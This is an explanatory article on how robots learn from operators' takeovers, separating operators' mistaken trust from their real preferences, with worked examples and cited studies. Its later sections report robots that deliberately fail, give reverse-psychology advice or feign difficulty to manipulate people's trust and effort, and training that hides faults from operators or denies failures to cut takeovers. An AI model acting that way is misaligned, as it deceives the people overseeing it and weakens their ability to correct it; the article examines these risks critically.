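Trust lags behind performance, so an operator may take over because of a fault that the robot no longer has. In the earlier example of Lee and Moray's first trust model, a fault lowered trust from 7 to 4, and it then recovered to 5.2, 5.9 and 6.4 over three normal trials. If the operator's self-confidence is 6, trust stays below it for the faulty trial and the first two normal ones, so the rule predicts manual control on all three.

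Suppose the robot corrected the fault straight after the faulty trial. One takeover would then count against the faulty behaviour and two against the corrected behaviour, so a learner that gives each takeover equal weight might undo the correction.

Spencer and colleagues' method allows for some delay by assigning blame to the last 15 steps before a takeover, not just the final one. They chose 15 mainly because the car plans that many steps ahead, a period usually much longer than a driver's reaction time. This could cover the seconds between a mistake and the driver's response, but not distrust carried over from a previous run. That distrust may last much longer if the operator, while working by hand, can't see how the robot would perform.

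How the robot updates its behaviour also affects the lag. According to *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people find out what a robot has learned mostly by watching how its behaviour changes. If it changes after each correction, they can see how it interpreted that correction. They get less feedback if it saves up corrections and changes all at once, and they may not know which correction made the difference. Operators are then more likely to be reacting to how the robot behaved before the update.

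### Learning while trust changes

The same takeover rate can mean different things over time. Luo and colleagues found that takeovers became rarer as their simulated robot improved, and took this as a sign that the takeovers carried useful information. That explanation is reasonable because their simulated operators judged the robot by a fixed standard, but a real person's standard may change. Anthropic's testers, for example, refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on. The commands hadn't become any safer, but a learner that used the refusal rate to measure its own performance would register a large improvement.

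Trust can also fall because of the takeovers themselves. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) estimates how people's trust in an object-collecting robot changed from one trial to the next. Trust fell when the robot failed, and also when people interrupted it. If this effect is real, one mistaken takeover makes another more likely. The learner might then treat a run of takeovers as growing evidence against the robot, even though the robot had done nothing new.

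An operator whose trust goes up and down will accept a manoeuvre one day and interrupt it another. Spencer and colleagues tested the effect of inconsistency in a car-racing game, using a simulated expert that often gave very different scores to similar situations. The cars' performance improved quickly at first but then levelled off. Spencer and colleagues suggest that a human novice might have a similar effect. More data of the same kind may not help, because the labels contradict each other.

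Even a method designed for imperfect corrections can depend on operators' trust growing as the robot improves. The bonus that Teegavarapu and colleagues give to takeovers is supposed to fade as the robot gets better and people stop intervening, until the robot follows only the task reward. But some operators in Lee's experiments favoured manual control whatever the automation did. If such an operator never stops taking over, the bonus never fully fades, and the robot keeps getting extra reward for doing things the operator's way.

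### When takeovers are good evidence

The errors above occur only when operators misjudge the robot or themselves. If few operators do, takeovers can be very informative. If only 5% of the corridor operators distrusted the robot, instead of half, three takeovers would make it 95% likely that the operator dislikes the corridor. In general, if a share *q* of operators take over with chance 0.8 whatever they want, the odds that an operator who takes over dislikes the corridor can rise to almost 1/*q*. A designer who selects operators carefully, or trains them to know the robot's strengths and weaknesses, can therefore learn much more from each takeover.

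An operator's judgment seems to matter more than skill, at least for the method of Luo and colleagues. In a simulated walking task, they varied how well the operator could walk and judge the robot's walking. The table shows how well the robot then walked, where 100 is a reference expert's score.

| Operator's own walking score | Poor judge | Middling judge | Good judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 | 34 | 67 | 103 |
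| About 110 | 79 | 86 | 109 |

A robot did better with an operator who walked badly but judged well than with one who walked well but judged badly, though the score of 79 varied enormously between runs, so the exact gap is uncertain. The result supports Luo and colleagues' view that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it. It is also the most direct evidence here that an operator's false beliefs can spoil what a robot learns. However, the operators were simulated, and their judgment was poor in general rather than biased for or against the robot.

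Takeovers by a skilled person have also worked well on real robots. Luo and colleagues had an expert user supervise a robot arm as it learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres to spare. After six rounds of practice, which took about 20 minutes, the arm succeeded in all 20 test attempts. It also learned to unfold cloth, succeeding 95% of the time after seven rounds.

Mistaken takeovers also do less harm when the robot has another source of information about its goal. Teegavarapu and colleagues reward the robot separately for completing the task and use takeovers mainly to suggest what it should try. A needless takeover may waste some of the robot's time, but it doesn't teach the robot that the pen belongs somewhere other than the bowl. On a harder task, in which a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, their method succeeded in half of the 30 test attempts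 and the best competing method in none.

Success on tasks like putting a peg in a hole is weak evidence that a robot can learn what people prefer, because whether the peg is in doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In the corridor, the route is bad only because the operator dislikes it, so the robot has no separate signal to check against. The robot could first watch the operator on tasks where everyone agrees on the goal, as in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). An operator who keeps taking over when the robot is about to succeed at one of those tasks probably distrusts it in the corridor too.

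## Ways to tell an operator's beliefs from their goals

### Watching what the operator does next

The delivery robot's estimate stayed at 67% however often its operator took over in the corridor, because the takeovers alone didn't show whether the operator disliked the route or distrusted the robot. To help distinguish between these explanations, the robot can also record where the operator drives after taking over.

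Suppose an operator who doesn't mind the corridor has a 90% chance of driving on through it by hand, and an operator who dislikes it has a 10% chance. If the operator drives through, the probability of dislike falls from 67% (odds of about 2 to 1) to about 18% (2 to 9). If the operator backs out and goes round, it rises to about 95% (18 to 1). Observing the route once is more informative than observing any number of takeovers, because distrust of the robot doesn't affect where these operators drive by hand.

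The same evidence could separate the two pump operators who took over equally often, one because they lost 6 points for each under-heated litre and the other because they expected far too many such litres. Once on manual, either could slow the pump, giving up 3 points of output for each litre saved from under-heating. The first operator would do this, but the second wouldn't. If the second operator also overestimates how many litres slowing the pump would save, however, the two will behave alike again, so the method works best when the operator is mistaken only about the machine.

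It can also fail when the operator dislikes only the robot driving itself through the corridor. For example, people who walk there may be alarmed by a robot that steers itself but not by one that somebody is steering. If half of the operators with a dislike are of this kind, and they drive through by hand 90% of the time, seeing the operator drive through lowers the 67% only to 53%. If all of them are, the figure stays at 67%. Operators may also carry on through the corridor because the robot is already halfway along it.

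A person's choice of route is stronger evidence of their goals than the details of how they steer, because choosing to turn left instead of right takes much less skill. In the experiment by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A learner that inferred goals from every joystick movement would often be learning from clumsy steering.

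### Asking about trust and self-confidence

A learner could also ask operators to rate their trust and self-confidence, as Lee and Moray did, and include the answers in its model of takeovers. In the corridor, a perfectly accurate report that the operator trusts the robot would raise the 67% to 99.8%. An equally accurate report of distrust would lower it to 50%, because distrustful operators take over equally often whatever they want. A report of distrust wouldn't reveal the operator's wishes, but it would show that the robot shouldn't infer them from the takeovers.

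Real ratings are less accurate. If 80% of distrustful operators and 20% of the others give a low rating, a high rating raises the 67% to 83% and a low one reduces it to 56%. These figures assume that the rating reflects only trust, but an operator who dislikes the corridor may give the robot a low rating for using it.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, collected ratings and interventions together. They analysed data from 222 people who watched videos of a robot arm clearing three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. For each object, people could let the robot try or pick the object up themselves. After each one they answered four of Muir's questions about trust. They knew how the team would score:

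| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If *b* is the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed, the model is:

P(leave it to the robot) = S(*b* × score for success + (1 − *b*) × score for failure)

S is an S-shaped curve like Lee and Moray's, and *b*, the chance of success a person gives the robot, depends on trust. For the wine glass, a person is equally likely to step in or not when *b* is 0.75. Someone who gives the robot a 90% chance leaves the glass to it 86% of the time, while someone who gives it a 60% chance does so 14% of the time. Both want the same thing, so in the model, the whole difference comes from their beliefs.

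Including trust improved the fit only slightly. The log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes the observed choices, rose from −156.40 to −153.37. The whole set of choices became about 20 times as probable, but the model with trust has at least three more adjustable numbers, and a standard penalty for those would cancel nearly all of the gain. The small improvement is consistent with the weak correlations between trust and use in other experiments. The model also leaves out self-confidence. It scores stepping in as 0 every time, with no allowance for the chance that the person will drop a glass.

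Frequent questions are also a nuisance. Akash and colleagues infer trust from behaviour because they consider it impractical to keep surveying people during real-time work. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) similarly treats the takeover as one of the observations from which a robot estimates trust. That may be fine for predicting the next takeover, but it is circular to explain a takeover by distrust that was inferred from it.

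Engineers therefore need a measure of trust that doesn't come from takeovers. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) mentions earlier work that estimated trust from eye movements, and from brain activity combined with the skin's electrical response. Gaze is more practical, but Patton found only a modest link between trust and monitoring, so gaze would be a rough guide to one person's trust.

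Trust ratings may not rise even when a machine becomes more useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot learned to predict when a person's help would be valuable. In tests with people, it explored better and gave its supervisors less work. Yet average trust ratings for the three strategies tested were between 3.35 and 3.73 and did not differ significantly (p = .331). Trust was slightly higher when the robot called for help at fixed thresholds, probably because those alerts came at obvious moments, such as when the robot had stopped.

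### Estimating beliefs and wishes together

Another approach is to watch the operator in enough different situations that only one combination of beliefs and goals fits their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists have attempted this. A person's choices alone provide fewer numbers than there are unknown beliefs and rewards, so the researcher has to know or assume something in advance.

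One option is to study people whose goal is obvious. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players. Researchers can assume the players want to win, so where they choose to serve reveals what they believe about their chances. Researchers can instead assume that people's beliefs are accurate and work out their rewards. This is common in economics, but it isn't an option for a learner that must allow for mistaken trust. Even with accurate beliefs, the researcher needs further information, such as the reward for one action in every situation. A designer might choose manual control as that action and set its reward to zero, but Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong choice distorts the estimated rewards while the model still fits the behaviour perfectly.

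In the pump example, a task with a known reward can help separate beliefs from goals. Suppose operators practise for a score, and lose 2 points for each under-heated litre and, as before, 10 points for taking over. An operator who expects two under-heated litres expects to lose 4 points, and leaves the controller on. An operator who expects twelve expects to lose 24, and takes over. By varying the penalty per litre, the learner finds that the first operator switches at 5 points and the second at about 0.83. Dividing 10 by those penalties gives the number of litres each expects, 2 and 12. In ordinary work, their takeover rates imply that both expect to lose 12 points if they leave the controller on. The learner divides 12 by each operator's expected number of litres and correctly concludes that the first operator counts each under-heated litre as a loss of 6 points and the second as a loss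 of 1.

This works only if operators bring the same expectations to practice as to real work and, during practice, care only about the score. An operator who can't help thinking about somebody getting ill will add that worry to the charge and seem more distrustful than they are.

In the corridor example, the robot could cross an open hall where nobody objects to it. Suppose distrustful operators take over there 80% of the time and other operators do so 10% of the time. Three crossings without a takeover would raise the 67% estimate to 99%, and three takeovers would lower it to 50%.

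*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes an algorithm based on the assumption that people's actions would be near-optimal if the world worked as they believe it does. People first perform tasks with known goals, and the algorithm searches for the beliefs that best explain their actions. It then keeps those beliefs fixed while it infers people's goals in new tasks.

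One known task isn't enough to work out a person's beliefs. If the only task is to reach a particular square, any button press fits the belief that every button leads there. Using several targets rules this out, since the same beliefs have to explain journeys in different directions. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the program to beliefs in which each button has an effect that some button really could have. This helped when the person's confusion was the same everywhere, but not reliably when it varied from place to place.

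One method learns an operator's beliefs first, then uses them to infer the operator's goals. It succeeded in a test on simulated people who had their controls mixed up, so that "left" might move them down. A standard method that assumed these people's beliefs were correct failed to identify what they wanted. A third method, which estimated beliefs and goals at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

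Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. The program inferred that people flew as if the game ran more slowly than it did. When they pressed a button, the program calculated where that press would have taken them in the slower game, and steered there. With this help, people landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

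The result shows that the learned beliefs were useful, but not necessarily that they were accurate, because the assistance cut the lander's average speed by 30%. Slowing down would probably help any player, whatever they believed about the game. The method also assumes that beliefs stay the same. That may be reasonable for a practised player's sense of gravity, but trust in a robot can change after one failure.

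*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, by Rohin Shah and three colleagues, describes a more ambitious program, which learns a person's whole way of planning without being given a list of biases to look for. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, they assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the person plans fairly well or that the program is given the goals of some tasks. Without one of these two extra assumptions, the program could infer that a competent person was trying to achieve the exact opposite of what they wanted.

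The test used 12 kinds of simulated people moving around a grid, including short-sighted ones and overconfident ones, who underestimated the risk of slipping off course. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a program could collect by pursuing the goals it had inferred.

| What the program assumed or knew | Average of all 12 | Overconfident | Overconfident with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
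| Planning is perfect | 67% | 88% | 7% |
| Planning is good, with random errors | 80% | 71% | 84% |
| Goals known on 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 90% | 82% | 79% |
| Planning starts out as near-perfect, then adjusts | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| No known goals and no such start | 3% | 3% | 3% |

On average, learning how people plan worked better than either fixed assumption. For overconfident people, though, the better fixed assumption did about as well as learning. The wrong one could fail badly, as the 7% shows. The bottom row matters most for takeovers because it shows how little a flexible learner can achieve without some outside information.

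Much of the remaining loss came from the neural network that imitated human planning. For a perfect planner, an exact calculation recovered 98% of the reward, while the network recovered 87%. Networks have improved much since 2019, so that gap may have shrunk, but even with better networks the method would still require either known goals or an assumption that the person is competent.

A known bias can even make a person's goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie beyond a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behavior doesn't reveal their preference, while an optimist risks the hole to reach the reward they prefer. An operator known to be overconfident might similarly reveal which route they prefer by attempting one that a more careful operator would avoid.

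*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) recovers the internal assumptions of an agent searching for rewards, and its method can also detect false beliefs. But in its experiments, the agent planned in the way the method assumes. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider it practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture how human preferences lead to behaviour, so they developed mathematical tools for working out which errors in the model still leave an inference sound.

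A learner that has an estimate of the operator's beliefs can treat a takeover as feedback on what the operator expected to happen. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes assigning a person's feedback to the behaviour they believed they saw. It cites a case in which people watching a video praised a robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. Their praise should count in favour of grasping balls. Likewise, if an operator took over because they expected a crash, the takeover should count against crashing rather than against the corridor.

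### Correcting the beliefs first

A designer can also try to correct operators' beliefs before treating their takeovers as evidence. If training cut the share of distrustful operators from half to a tenth, three takeovers in the corridor would imply a 91% chance of dislike, up from 67%.

Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, uses "assurance" for any property or behaviour of a machine that raises or lowers a user's trust. For example, a vehicle might display its estimated chance of success or warn that a mission isn't going as expected. Assurances are equally useful whether they correctly raise or lower trust.

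Feedback should cover the person and the machine separately. Patton's participants got feedback only on their own answers, and many left a helpful aid switched off. A pump operator could practise on recorded disturbances and then see how they and the controller had each handled them. This would correct self-confidence as well as trust, which a better display of the controller's record wouldn't do.

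Operators also need to see how the machine is doing while they have control. In Gao and Lee's model, operators who could see this handed back control much sooner after a repair. In practice, a controller that isn't in charge can show only what it would have done. Showing the temperature that would have resulted would require a simulation, which operators would also have to trust.

An operator may misjudge what a robot is trying to do and how well it can do it. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) describes a method for calibrating what people and robots believe about each other's intentions and capabilities. In its experiments, the method improved team performance and people's trust in the robot.

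But more information isn't always better. In Akash and colleagues' simulated building searches, a search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 in light armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. Light armour was therefore faster on average unless the chance of gunmen exceeded 20%. The simplest display showed the robot's finding and its recommendation, and a fuller one added a bar showing how much danger the robot had detected. The bar helps people judge a recommendation, but reading it takes time and effort. They found that the team could do better when the robot adjusted how much information it showed to the person's estimated trust and workload.

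Correcting operators' beliefs doesn't help to interpret past takeovers, and the correction may not last. A robot that learns from its operators keeps changing, so an operator who knew it well in March may misjudge it in June. Training can also spread the designer's mistakes. If the designer wrongly thinks the robot is safe in the loading bay and convinces the operators, they will stop making the takeovers that would have exposed the error. Some people will still take over because they like being in control, as the test pilots did on the stability flights.

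### Planning around the operator's trust

Chen and colleagues also used their table-clearing data to build a robot that takes the person's trust into account when choosing what to do. It keeps a running estimate of that trust, predicts how each possible action would change it, and chooses the sequence of actions with the highest expected score. Engineers call this kind of planning problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, because the plan depends on something hidden, in this case trust.

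The trust-aware robot cleared the bottles first, because even people who didn't trust it much would let it, and left the wine glass until last. A second robot ignored trust and started with the glass, the most valuable object. Neither robot ever dropped anything, so every intervention was unnecessary. Among 201 people online, the trust-aware robot had 54% fewer interventions on the can and 31% fewer on the glass than the second robot. Among 20 people working with a real robot, the trust-aware version had no interventions on the can and 71% fewer on the glass.

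Both groups had the same scoring rules and equally capable robots. Changing only the order of the objects removed most of the takeovers in the laboratory. A learner that inferred from those takeovers that people dislike robots handling glassware would have been badly wrong.

But a trust-aware robot can make the opposite mistake. Chen and colleagues' robot is given the rewards, so it can attribute every surprising intervention to a lack of trust. In the corridor, a robot built on the same assumption would respond to a real dislike of the route by trying to gain the operator's trust. To avoid this, it would have to treat both trust and wishes as unknown, which requires the extra information needed for joint inference.

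Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that would drop the wine glass 90% of the time. Leaving the glass to this robot is worth −7.8 points on average, so the person should step in. The researchers reduced the score for clearing a bottle to 0.3 and allowed the robot to fail on purpose. The robot began with the can, which tested whether the person would intervene. If they didn't, it deliberately failed with the bottles to lower their trust before it reached for the glass.

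Failing with all three bottles loses 0.9 points, but is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to rescue the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the robot averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust.

Chen and colleagues describe this as calibrating trust, and the person does end up with a better idea of what will happen to the glass, but a worse idea of how the robot handles bottles. The arm in the experiment couldn't speak, but a robot that could would do better to say that it often drops glasses. That would protect the glass without misleading anyone about the bottles.

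In their paper on reverse psychology, Guo and colleagues simulated a robot that advises a person whether to wear protective gear at each of 15 sites. They compared two models of how a distrustful person might behave. In the "disuse" model, the person ignores the robot and decides for themselves, while in the "reverse psychology" model, they do the opposite of what it recommends.

With a disuse model, the robot gained nothing by misleading anyone. With a reverse-psychology model, it could get a distrustful person to wear the gear by advising against it. The advice would then look wrong, which would lower trust further and make the person even more predictable. When trust was near the middle of the scale, the robot sometimes chose to lower it, because one failure changed trust more than one success and so made the person predictable sooner.

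To prevent this, Guo and colleagues added a "trust-seeking" bonus, which shrinks over time. The robot receives it when its advice turns out to match the actual danger, so despite its name, the bonus rewards correct advice. When trust began at 0.67, the bonus barely changed the team's average score (−801 with it and −798 without). But honest advice lowers the score when people use reverse psychology and do the opposite of what the robot recommends. This happened when trust began at 0.33, where the bonus lowered the score from −768 to −833 while raising final trust from 0.22 to 0.35.

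When trust started low and the simulated person ignored the robot, the robot did worse if its model wrongly assumed reverse psychology, scoring −809 compared with −711 with the right model. No people took part, so the simulation doesn't show how common reverse psychology is.

A robot can also mislead people who trust it completely. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), a person and a robot set a table over two turns. Both want plates on the table, but each prefers the other to carry them. If the person knows how little effort carrying takes the robot, the robot brings all four plates and scores 2.4, while the person scores 4. If the person doesn't know, and assumes that the robot never acts to create an impression, the robot brings one plate and stops. The person concludes that carrying must be hard for it and brings two more. The robot then scores 2.8 and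 the person 2.

Misleading behaviour was the robot's best plan, given its own goal and its model of how people interpret its actions. Nobody had programmed it to deceive. Losey and Sadigh point out that such influence could be useful when people rely too much on an assistive robot and ought to do more themselves. But in the example, the table ended up with one fewer plate, and the robot increased the person's work for its own benefit.

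### Fewer takeovers without better behaviour

A designer may reward a machine for avoiding takeovers without modelling trust at all. Luo and colleagues' method gives a penalty at each takeover, and Korkmaz and Bıyık mention another that adds a cost to keep interventions to a minimum. The idea is that a machine which behaves better will need less correction. But takeovers depend on two things:

takeovers = faults × share of faults that lead the operator to step in

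Suppose a robot makes 10 faults in 100 runs, and its operator takes over for half of those faults, or five times. If training reduces the faults to six, takeovers fall to three. If training instead makes the faults harder to see, so that the operator takes over for only a fifth of them, takeovers fall to two, but the robot still makes 10 faults. A penalty on takeovers favours the second result. The robot doesn't need a concept of trust for this to happen, because training strengthens whatever behaviour is followed by fewer penalties.

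Machines that communicate have even more ways to look reliable. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates how people's trust changed after a robot failed, depending on how the robot responded. High trust stayed high 88% of the time when the robot denied the failure, 83% when it gave a short explanation and 74% when it gave a long one. Trust that was already low never recovered after a denial, but it recovered 10% of the time after a long explanation. A robot trained to keep its users' trust high would therefore learn to deny its failures, at least with people who still trusted it.

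Designers can measure task success separately from how often the operator takes control. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) tracks the share of a robot's steps that were under human control over the last five attempts, and also reports how often the trained robot completes its task. If human control falls while success rises, the robot is probably improving. If human control falls but success stays the same, the operator may have stopped noticing faults or stopped caring about them.

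When success depends on the operator's own preferences, a designer could ask operators to review a random sample of the runs they left alone, with the results fully visible. If an operator objects to many of these runs, their failure to step in didn't mean they approved of the robot's behaviour.
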